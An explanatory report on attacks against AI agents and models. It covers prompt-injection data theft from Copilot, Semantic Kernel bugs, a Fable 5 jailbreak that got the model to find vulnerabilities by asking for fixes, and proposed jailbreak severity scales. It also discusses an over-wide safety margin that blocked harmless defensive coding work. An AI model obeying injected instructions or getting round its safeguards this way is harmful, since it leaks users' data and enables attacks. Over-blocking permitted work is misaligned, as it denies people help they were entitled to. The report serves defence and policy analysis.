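Microsoft assigned SearchLeak the identifier CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026, according to The Next Web, and has since patched it. Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical, although The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gives Microsoft's numerical score as only 6.5. Varonis doesn't specify which component Microsoft changed. But the attack needed all three weaknesses, and two were familiar kinds of web bug, so Microsoft could have stopped it by fixing either one, without retraining the model.

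Better training might not have helped much with the remaining weakness either, because the search page passed the attacker's text to Copilot as if the user had typed it. Even a model that never obeyed instructions in emails or documents might still have followed it. In EchoLeak, the attacker's text at least reached the model as part of an email.

Both attacks also got data out through a Microsoft service that the browser trusted. Microsoft evidently did not find every such route when it fixed one of them. Varonis also found a one-click data theft chain in the consumer version of Copilot, CVE-2026-24301, which United Nations University calls CoSnitch.

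### Bugs in the software that runs agents

Many developers build agents with a framework, a package of ready-made code that connects a model to its tools. A mistake in the framework can affect every agent built with it. In May 2026 Microsoft published details of two vulnerabilities in its open-source framework, Semantic Kernel.

In the first, CVE-2026-26030, the framework inserted search terms chosen by the model into code and ran it. Developers had anticipated the danger and blocked certain terms, but their list was incomplete. An attacker who could influence the agent's input could therefore run programs on its host computer. Microsoft replaced this check with one that permits only a short list of safe operations.

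CVE-2026-25592 involved a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can run code without touching the computer that hosts it. Developers had accidentally given the model access to a function that copies files out of the sandbox, and the function didn't check where it was putting them. An attacker could use it to place a harmful program on the host. Microsoft removed the model's access to the function and limited which folders the function could write to, much as the engineers in the file server example limited which folder guests could read from.

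These are ordinary patches. Users can install a numbered version that contains the fix, and it works however cleverly someone manipulates the model.

### How often the model is part of the attack

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability as a software vulnerability "triggered by the action of LLMs", or large language models. For example, a model may write code that another program runs, choose a dangerous setting for a tool, or produce output that a web page displays unsafely. The definition excludes the many vulnerabilities in AI software that have nothing to do with how a model behaves. A bug that an attacker can exploit just by getting someone to load a malicious file doesn't count, even if the file contains a model.

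The researchers collected 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source AI components. Five security researchers reviewed them and kept 116, of which 41 were LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities. In 20 of those, software ran code or expressions that a model had produced. Seven involved database queries written by a model, and another seven involved an agent's use of tools. The remaining seven came from displaying or interpreting a model's output unsafely.

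Just over half of the 41 (51.2%) had a critical severity rating. That is a high proportion, but the sample is small, and the components came from a list of bug bounty targets, which may not be typical. The sample also leaves out closed products such as Copilot.

Ma and colleagues then asked AI repair tools to fix the vulnerabilities. Across 20 combinations of tool and model, the tools repaired an average of 25.8%. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-5.2-Codex, which are well behind today's best, so the success rate is probably out of date. The tools' mistakes are still instructive. In LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data, a model could write a database command that created files on the computer. One repair tool tried to prevent this by blocking dangerous words, but it also blocked harmless queries that contained them. LlamaIndex's developers had instead used the database's permission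 system to forbid the dangerous action, however the model worded its command.

The researchers tested each repair by replaying harmful model outputs instead of trying to jailbreak a live model. They call jailbreaking an "upstream" issue outside the study's scope. A successful repair therefore had to protect the rest of the system from a model that was already producing what an attacker wanted.

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, also found mostly familiar bugs. They studied 295 security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 on GitHub, a site where developers share code. All of the advisories mentioned language models or related software. The study found no new class of weakness at the level of code, and the most common weaknesses were long-established ones, such as running an attacker's text as code or commands.

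The researchers also sorted a random sample of 100 advisories by OWASP's risk categories for language model applications, allowing more than one category per advisory. Supply chain problems, such as faults in third-party components, appeared in 44. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more freedom or permissions than is safe, appeared in 20, and prompt injection in 18. The last two often occurred together, with 10 advisories involving both.

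The absence of a new weakness class is not very surprising, because GitHub's advisories describe faults in software packages and are unlikely to include a model's failure to refuse a request. Shifat and colleagues point out that the advisories also have no field for whether a model took part in the attack. An administrator may therefore learn that a package can run an attacker's code, but not that the attacker could make this happen by sending the agent an email.

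### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the permissions it needs for its task. An agent that summarises email has to read messages, but it doesn't need to send them or delete files. David C advises designers to assume that a successful prompt injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. If that much harm would be unacceptable, the agent has too many permissions or needs firmer controls on how it uses them.

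Willison (2025) identifies three features that, combined in one system, make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious content, and a way to send data out. EchoLeak had all three. Removing any one would prevent this kind of theft, although an agent with no way to send data out could still damage files.

Another remedy is to keep trusted instructions apart from untrusted data. A model may still follow instructions in outside content that is labelled as data, so a stronger approach is to enforce the separation with ordinary software. Reddy and Gujral suggest grouping sources by how much the organisation trusts them and answering each question from only one group, with outside content available when the user asks for it. If Copilot had worked this way, the model would normally not have processed the outsider's email together with the company's documents.

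Designers can also divide the work between two models. One sees only the user's request and controls the tools. The other reads outside content but has no tools, and can pass back only limited answers, such as a date or a choice from a fixed list. An instruction hidden in an email might still make the second model return a wrong date, but that model couldn't pass on an instruction to send a file.

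Software can also check an agent's actions before they take effect. It might block contact with unfamiliar addresses or ask the user to approve a payment. Microsoft recommends treating any tool setting that a model can influence as if an attacker had chosen it.

All these measures make an agent less useful or convenient. An employee might want Copilot to compare a customer's email with an internal contract, which requires both trusted and untrusted material. Frequent requests for approval slow work down, and people may start approving them unread. Reddy and Gujral have not tested their proposed combination of measures in practice.

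### Does the fault lie in the system or the model?

Microsoft concludes from the Semantic Kernel cases that the vulnerability was in software that trusted the models' output. The models worked as intended when they turned language into tool commands. In Microsoft's words, "your LLM is not a security boundary". NVIDIA makes a similar argument against giving models CVE numbers.

Treating the surrounding software as the source of the vulnerability has practical advantages. Developers can't guarantee that a model will resist every jailbreak or injection, but they can guarantee that a particular tool won't write outside a particular folder. A system with such limits stays within its security policy even when the model fails. This approach also identifies someone who can issue a patch.

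Developers train models to give the developer's instructions priority over instructions in data, and Microsoft put a classifier in front of Copilot to catch injected instructions. When an outsider takes over an agent anyway, those defences have failed, so the model is not working as designed.

The main objection is that the surrounding software can't always make up for the model's weakness. The print service's programmer could fix the flaw by checking who had asked for the file. But an agent's request may come from a mixture of the user's words and an outsider's, which the model can't reliably tell apart, and this is why David C doubts that a full fix is possible. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP also calls prompt injection an "unresolved problem" within the architecture of generative AI.

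Suppose a company has an agent with permission to read and pay invoices. A fraudster sends an invoice with text that persuades the agent to approve it. The agent has used each tool as the company allowed. The company can set a payment limit, accept only known suppliers or require a person's approval. Each control reduces the possible loss, but if the agent makes any decisions by itself, some will still depend on the model's judgement.

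The system view works well for the Semantic Kernel bugs, where the software gave the model powers it never needed, but less well for the invoice agent, whose job requires the power the fraudster misuses. Someone who finds a way to hijack such an agent should report it to both the company that built the agent and the company that developed the model. The agent's builder can restrict its permissions straight away, and the model's developer can use the example to make the same trick less likely to work elsewhere.

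## What happened when a government acted on a reported jailbreak?

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, and Fable 5 stayed offline for about two and a half weeks. Officials called the jailbreak serious and Anthropic called it minor. Apparently only one outside expert had read the report, and she said it didn't describe a jailbreak.

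### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic says the model underlying both is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, while Fable 5 had more safeguards and was for general use. Fable 5 passed certain risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

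Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials and then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say the subject came up on a call about something else, while a person quoted in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) says the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

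The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and allowed the company 90 minutes to take both models down. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

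Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

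### What the Amazon researchers did

Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and read the report at Anthropic's request, gives the most detailed description of it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the website of her company, Luta Security. She says the researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review code for security problems, using open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

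Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. This is compatible with Moussouris's account, since a common way to test a patch is to try the attack it should stop. It also shows why the finding worried people, because an attacker can use the flaws a model finds while fixing code.

The UK's AISI also tested Fable 5. According to a description quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), its testers spent two further days extending a jailbreak until it sometimes allowed several malicious steps with tools. That sounds more serious than a request for repairs, and it fits poorly with Anthropic's statement of 12 June that nobody had shown it a concerning jailbreak with a harmful result. It is unclear whether AISI's work influenced the order.

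### Three judgements of the same finding

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the government's case in a post on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a trusted partner had got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix this or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the controls when he declined. Sacks thought a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon was hard to describe as anything but serious.

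A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). The article also reports the administration's claim that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Neither Moussouris's nor Anthropic's description of the Amazon report supports this claim. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

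The Commerce Department's formal reason was broader. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would deploy the models (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre (S&P Global, 2026). Other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and Kessler said the rules did not require them to.

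Anthropic called the technique a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and objected to treating it as grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that new releases would practically stop if every developer had to meet that standard. It later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

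Those tests come from Anthropic, which was trying to get its main product back on sale while preparing to list its shares. Moussouris's judgement provides some independent support, and she told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her. She went further than Anthropic did and said "That is not a guardrail bypass," since in her view the report described defensive work that a capable model ought to do.

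Dozens of security professionals also signed an open letter against the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they argued Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories knew from daily work what other models could do, but Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read the Amazon report, so the letter is weak evidence about what the report contained.

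Much of the dispute was about whether to judge the jailbreak by what Amazon had obtained with it or by what someone else might obtain. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they hadn't reached the level of Mythos (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Someone who believes that will find little reassurance in GPT-5.5's ability to find the same bugs, because they are worried about what else Fable 5 might find once its safeguards fail.

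Anthropic's comparison doesn't fully answer that fear. Weaker models succeeded on the code in the report, which suggests that its flaws were easy to find. A better test would have applied the same technique to code whose flaws only a Mythos-level model could find. But the government didn't publicly show that the technique worked on such code, even though it was imposing the restriction.

The jailbreak alone can't explain the order, which also covered Mythos 5. That model had fewer safeguards to bypass, and only organisations Anthropic trusted could use it. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was seeking emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos. Tom's Hardware mentions a report that officials suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. Anthropic said the White House hadn't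 raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

The administration and Anthropic were already in conflict over military use of Anthropic's models. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the decision, while Senator Mark Warner questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were driving it. The episode is therefore only limited evidence of how a government would treat a jailbreak at a company it trusted.

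### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a disguised attack has to look very safe to get through. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch, and security workers joked on the first day about how little the model would help them with.

Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks requests in the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, but not the harmful behaviour the classifiers are meant to stop. It classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor, including Amazon's, which it said had unlocked only routine defensive work.

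It is debatable whether Amazon's jailbreak stayed within the margin. Anthropic puts an ambiguous group of requests between the harmless ones and the clearly harmful ones, and its classifiers should block that group too. Its example of an ambiguous request is one to find security vulnerabilities. Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to find them, although the stated purpose was repair. An evaluator could put the result inside the margin because of that purpose, or outside it because of the information obtained.

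The margin also makes it hard to say whether there was a jailbreak at all. That depends on whether the safeguards were meant to prevent harmless work that Anthropic blocked only as a precaution. Moussouris in effect says they were not, while Anthropic says they were but considers the jailbreak minor. An outside tester sees only that the model refused one request and answered another, and can't tell how far the answer was from anything dangerous.

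A wider margin will therefore tend to produce more reports of jailbreaks, because testers have more harmless things to unblock. It also lets the developer easily defend itself by saying afterwards that whatever got through was inside the margin. That defence is much more believable if the developer published the boundary beforehand.

### The fix and what it cost

Nobody had defined what would count as fixing the problem. Herrera and Nolan mention press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. At the time, Willison quoted an Axios passage in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might be enough. Anthropic's engineers went to Washington, and by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse.

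On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on it. On 30 June the government withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It adds that the few answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did think the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to understand why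 their own department had restricted the model.

Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, but it gave no figure for this to compare with the 99%. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, she was wrong about the fix, at least for this technique, but the company's own description supports her second prediction. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so they have to work with whatever Fable 5 will still do.

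The fix may have added little security against what Amazon demonstrated, since blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. It would help with harder code, where the attacker would be limited to Opus 4.8's abilities. Amazon, which sells access to Fable 5, seems satisfied with that. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Amy Herzog, security chief of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, wrote that the new guardrails let customers use the model without giving adversaries "significant new security capabilities".

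Anthropic later retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to block fewer harmless requests, as the company explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A developer can narrow a safety margin once it has better examples of what to allow, although this change did not help programmers.

### Recalling a whole product

Amazon first reported the finding to Anthropic, as is usual in coordinated disclosure. The government also had the finding within two days of the model's release, and a day later it demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the model. There was no agreed period for Anthropic to investigate, and no severity score that either side accepted.

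Anthropic could withdraw the product only because the company hosts it. Kimi K2.7, which could find the same vulnerabilities according to Anthropic's tests, stayed available, so the order took a tool from defenders without removing the demonstrated ability from attackers. Anthropic could also have taken the smaller step of sending more coding requests to Opus 4.8 while it worked on a better classifier, which is roughly what the eventual fix does.

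The government's best reply is that it couldn't know on 12 June how far the jailbreak went. If the jailbreak had given anyone with an account access to Mythos-level abilities, waiting two weeks could have caused serious harm. A temporary suspension is a reasonable precaution when the possible harm is large. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. These arguments would justify a short pause for testing better than an open-ended licence requirement with no stated condition for ending it.

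The legal instrument was also poorly suited to the case. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used a confidential notice telling one company that it needed a licence. The regulation Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users from particular countries, but the order covered nearly all foreigners. Someone who prompts a hosted model receives an answer, not the model's parameters, so it is doubtful that the company has exported the technology at all.

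Other developers may conclude that it is risky to admit that a report describes a jailbreak, or that they should block far more than they need to. Moussouris thinks every US developer is now under pressure to block too much. Kessler told the House committee that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the president's executive order of 2 June.

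Anthropic wrote on 30 June that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and that it was drafting a severity scale with other companies. A severity score might have made both sides say whether they were rating the bugs Amazon found or the abilities the safeguard was meant to block, but it would not have settled whether to trust Anthropic with a model as capable as Mythos.

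## How should the seriousness of a jailbreak be graded?

The seriousness of a jailbreak depends mainly on how much harm it lets someone do that they couldn't have done otherwise. CVSS, the standard severity scale for software, doesn't measure this. It suits a hijacked AI agent that leaks files, but a jailbreak that produces only text scores zero, even if the text explains how to make a nerve agent. Anthropic, 0DIN, OWASP and an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum have each proposed alternatives. Anthropic's draft rightly starts with what the attacker gains, but it leaves open who decides what attackers could already do.

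### What CVSS counts as harm

Under CVSS version 3.1, an assessor rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. These ratings have the values 0, 0.22 and 0.56, and the formula combines them as follows:

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

C, I and A are the values for the three kinds of loss, and ISS is the impact sub-score. If the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the impact is 6.42 × ISS. The final score is the impact plus a figure for how easily an attacker can exploit the vulnerability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. But if the impact is zero, the final score is zero, no matter how easy the attack is.

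Suppose a user jailbreaks a public chatbot and gets instructions for a nerve agent. Nobody has read private data, altered anything or interrupted the service, so C, I and A are all 0. ISS is then 1 − (1 × 1 × 1) = 0, and the jailbreak scores 0.0. CVSS has another impact formula for damage that spreads beyond the vulnerable component, but it gives a slightly negative number when C, I and A are all 0, so the score is still 0.0. By contrast, a system prompt disclosure in the monitoring product REMS scored 5.3 under a newer version of CVSS.

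Now suppose an outsider's email makes an agent send out private files once its user clicks on something. Assessors would write this as AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N. The attacker works over a network (AV:N), needs no special conditions (AC:L) and has no account (PR:N). A victim has to do something (UI:R), and the damage stays within the vulnerable component (S:U). The loss of confidentiality is high, with no loss of integrity or availability. The calculation is:

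Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835

The sum is 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5. The formula also gives sensible results for other attacks on agents, as these hypothetical cases show.

| What happens | Losses | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a user instructions for a weapon | None | 0.0 |
| A shop's agent shows a logged-in customer someone else's order | Low confidentiality | 4.3 |
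| An agent sends out private files after its user clicks on something | High confidentiality | 6.5 |
| An agent sends out private files without any click | High confidentiality | 7.5 |
| An agent lets an outsider read, change and delete everything on a server | High in all three | 9.8 |

An assessor could avoid the zero by arguing that the chatbot lost integrity when it produced an answer its developer had forbidden. If the chatbot needs no login, a low loss of integrity scores 5.3 and a high loss scores 7.5. This one debatable judgement could therefore raise the score for the weapons instructions from zero to 7.5, the same as for the theft of every file on a server. A forbidden joke could get the same score by the same argument, because the formula doesn't account for what the text is about.

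CVSS 4.0, the latest version, has an optional label for vulnerabilities that could injure people, but the label doesn't change the score. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* argues that CVSS is still the right tool for many AI security findings, but that safety findings need an approach specific to the customer. A customer-specific approach makes sense for a shop that cares whether its chatbot is rude. It makes less sense for weapons instructions, because the people at risk are not the customer, and the risk to them doesn't depend on which company's chatbot gave the answer.

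### Standard scales applied to 56 attacks

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tested how well four existing scales distinguish between attacks on language models. The scales were CVSS, DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating, and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), in which assessors answer a few questions to decide how urgently to act. The test covered eight attacks of each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and the extraction of private data from models.

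Three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI) assigned the ratings. The researchers averaged them and checked the systems' reasoning. They also had the systems rate nine ordinary vulnerabilities that people had already scored, and the CVSS ratings exactly matched the human ones for seven. This is only modestly reassuring, because those public scores may have been in the systems' training data.

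The ratings varied little between attacks. For example, CVSS distinguishes attacks over a network from those that need physical access to a machine, but 55 of the 56 attacks were over a network. Attack difficulty was the only CVSS factor that varied much. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the existing scales are inadequate for attacks on language models and that researchers need to develop new ones.

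Low variation is weak evidence for that conclusion, since eight similar jailbreaks might really be about equally serious. The inconsistency of the study's ratings is better evidence. Under CVSS, the raters gave one of the jailbreaks, an automated method called PAIR, a high impact on integrity and a low one on confidentiality. Under the OWASP Risk Rating, they gave it 1 out of 9 for integrity and 8 out of 9 for confidentiality. They were rating the same attack both times, so they were evidently unsure what a jailbreak damages.

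The raters found some loss of confidentiality or integrity in each of the eight jailbreaks that work without access to a model's parameters, so none scored 0.0 under CVSS. The published scores range from 5.4 to 8.2, but three don't match the ratings they are supposed to come from. Applying the CVSS formula to the ratings gives a range of 3.7 to 8.2.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, in early July 2026, as Fable 5 came back online. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, says the scale is meant to help companies and governments discuss the risks when users get around a model's restrictions. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

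| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools, including weaker models, can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
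| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

In Anthropic's grading, capability gain concerns expertise in cyberattacks, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in handling language models. A jailbreak might take great skill with prompts and then produce something that even a professional hacker could not. Capability gain is lower if only a few of the model's answers work and an expert has to pick them out, because the attacker is still supplying the expertise.

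The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if it is public and easy to use and works on everything. Otherwise, an assessor may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software; the developer cannot block it quickly; or it is more dangerous when combined with other known jailbreaks.

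Anthropic illustrates capability gain with three versions of an example in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in very widely used Java software. Two versions are set in December 2021, when Log4Shell became public. Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it then, so the jailbreak is severe. The third is set today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model's output is essentially the same each time, and the level differs only because attackers today have other ways to get it.

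The rule against lowering a CJS level applies only within a single assessment, so a later assessment can assign a lower level if other tools have caught up. This makes a level hard to interpret unless the assessor also gives the date and the tools used for comparison. CVSS avoids some of this difficulty by keeping a fixed base score and using separate, optional ratings for things that change, such as whether working attack code is available.

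Because of the discoverability axis, a jailbreak scores lower if a researcher reports it only to the developer than if they post it online. This fairly reflects the current danger, since fewer attackers know about a privately reported jailbreak. But if developers use the score to decide how quickly to respond, they will respond more slowly to researchers who behaved responsibly. A developer could avoid this by basing its deadline on the score the jailbreak would get if it leaked.

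### Three other proposals

0DIN's Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) ranks techniques by how well they work across models, topics and scenarios. In *Jailbreak Evaluation*, 0DIN compares it to CVSS and lists the number of affected models, or "blast radius", as the first of three dimensions. Blast radius helps a coordinator decide how many companies to warn, but it is less useful to a single developer, because a technique that works only on the most capable model may be much more dangerous than one that works on thirty weak models, despite its smaller blast radius.

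OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System* (AIVSS) extends CVSS to AI systems. In the version public in August 2025, assessors keep several CVSS ratings, such as the privileges an attacker needs and whether a victim has to do anything. They also multiply together nine AI-specific ratings and a factor for the model's complexity.

Multiplying so many ratings magnifies small disagreements. If one assessor rates all nine factors 10% higher than another, the first assessor's product is about 2.4 times as large (1.1⁹ ≈ 2.36). A zero for any one factor would also make the whole product zero. At least one factor, the model's resistance to attack, describes the system and not the jailbreak. Two jailbreaks of the same model would presumably get the same rating on that factor, even if one was trivial and the other was universal.

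The Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers, made the most recent proposal in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style system covering capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. All three closely resemble axes of Anthropic's scale, which suggests that large developers are converging on the same criteria. This agreement is less impressive than it would be between independent groups, because several of these companies had already worked on Anthropic's draft.

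A common scale would help members of the Frontier Model Forum, who signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. A company that receives a warning about a jailbreak needs to know how serious the sender thinks it is. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* page gives jailbreaks as an example of "vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws", although some members, including Google and OpenAI, exclude them from their own vulnerability programmes.

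### Is breadth more important than hazard?

Anthropic calls universal jailbreaks the most concerning category and says narrow jailbreaks that unlock specific harmful behaviour are typically of low to moderate severity.

The best argument for this emphasis is that serious misuse usually takes many steps. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute describes universal jailbreaks as ones that let people carry out harmful processes requiring many interactions with a model, rather than just elicit a single toxic reply. Suppose a project requires ten separate answers and the attacker gets one try at each. A technique that works half the time, independently for each question, has about a 0.1% chance of getting all ten. If it works 95% of the time, the chance is about 60%.

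But a single answer could be enough for a major attack if it reveals a previously unknown way into software that runs on millions of servers, even if the jailbreak never works again. A jailbreak can also be very broad without being dangerous, such as one that unlocks every kind of rude joke.

Hazard should therefore come first, and breadth should measure how much of the hazardous work an attacker could complete. Anthropic's rule about zero capability gain follows this order, because breadth cannot raise the grade of a jailbreak that adds no capability. Above zero, the scale gives the two axes equal weight, so a jailbreak that scores 2 for capability gain and 1 for breadth gets the same total as one that scores 1 and 2, if the other scores match. The first might help an expert with one difficult task, and the second might help less skilled people with several easier ones. A government worried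 about attacks on power grids and a bank worried about fraud would probably disagree about which is worse.

Breadth is also hard to measure when a report first arrives. An outside researcher may have tried only three harmful requests, and might have to break the developer's terms of use to try more. Such a report shows only a narrow jailbreak, although the technique may be universal. The option to raise the severity level later helps only if someone at the developer runs the extra tests.

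The CJS scale covers only cyberattacks, so a jailbreak that also unlocked help with biological weapons would need a separate assessment. A single grade for all domains would be misleading because the same technique may work quickly in one domain and slowly or not at all in another. Davies reported that testers needed about five hours to jailbreak models for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

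### Who sets the baseline?

Capability gain depends on what an attacker could do without the jailbreak. Assessors who disagree about that baseline may score the same jailbreak differently, even if they agree on everything the model did.

A jailbreak's grade depends partly on whose abilities it is compared with. Anthropic gives its highest score to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or save experts a lot of time, and its draft distinguishes these from jailbreaks that help only novices. A jailbreak that lets a beginner do what any professional hacker can already do would score lower. That is reasonable if the main fear is a new kind of attack, but beginners far outnumber experts, so helping them could lead to many more ordinary attacks. Microsoft takes more account of this, since the content it investigates includes output that greatly reduces the expertise needed for harmful activity.

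Another choice is whether the baseline includes other companies' models. Anthropic counts them if they are widely available, even though most of them have safeguards too. Suppose two developers' models can each write a dangerous piece of malware, but only when jailbroken. If each developer counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both jailbreaks have a capability gain of zero, although an attacker without a jailbreak could not get the malware from either model. The baseline should include only what attackers can get from tools without a jailbreak, including open-weight models without refusals, which anyone can download.

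Open-weight models also quickly raise the baseline of what people can do without a jailbreak. If the best of them stay as close behind the leading closed models as they were in mid-2026, a capability that only a jailbreak unlocks today may be available without one by next summer. A similar change with Log4Shell took years instead of months.

Anthropic also uses the baseline to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. Its classifiers should block attempts to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, while Anthropic treats finding the rest as low-risk. When a competitor releases a better model, some requests may become low-risk, and a jailbreak that unlocked them would no longer reach the behaviour Anthropic is most concerned about.

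Capability gain is a good measure of how much one company's fix would help, and developers can defend using it because a fix achieves little if attackers can go elsewhere. But if every company follows this reasoning, each new release with weak safeguards gives the others a reason to treat their own jailbreaks as less serious, and severity scores fall even as the total risk rises. Governments may care more about that total risk, which capability gain doesn't measure.

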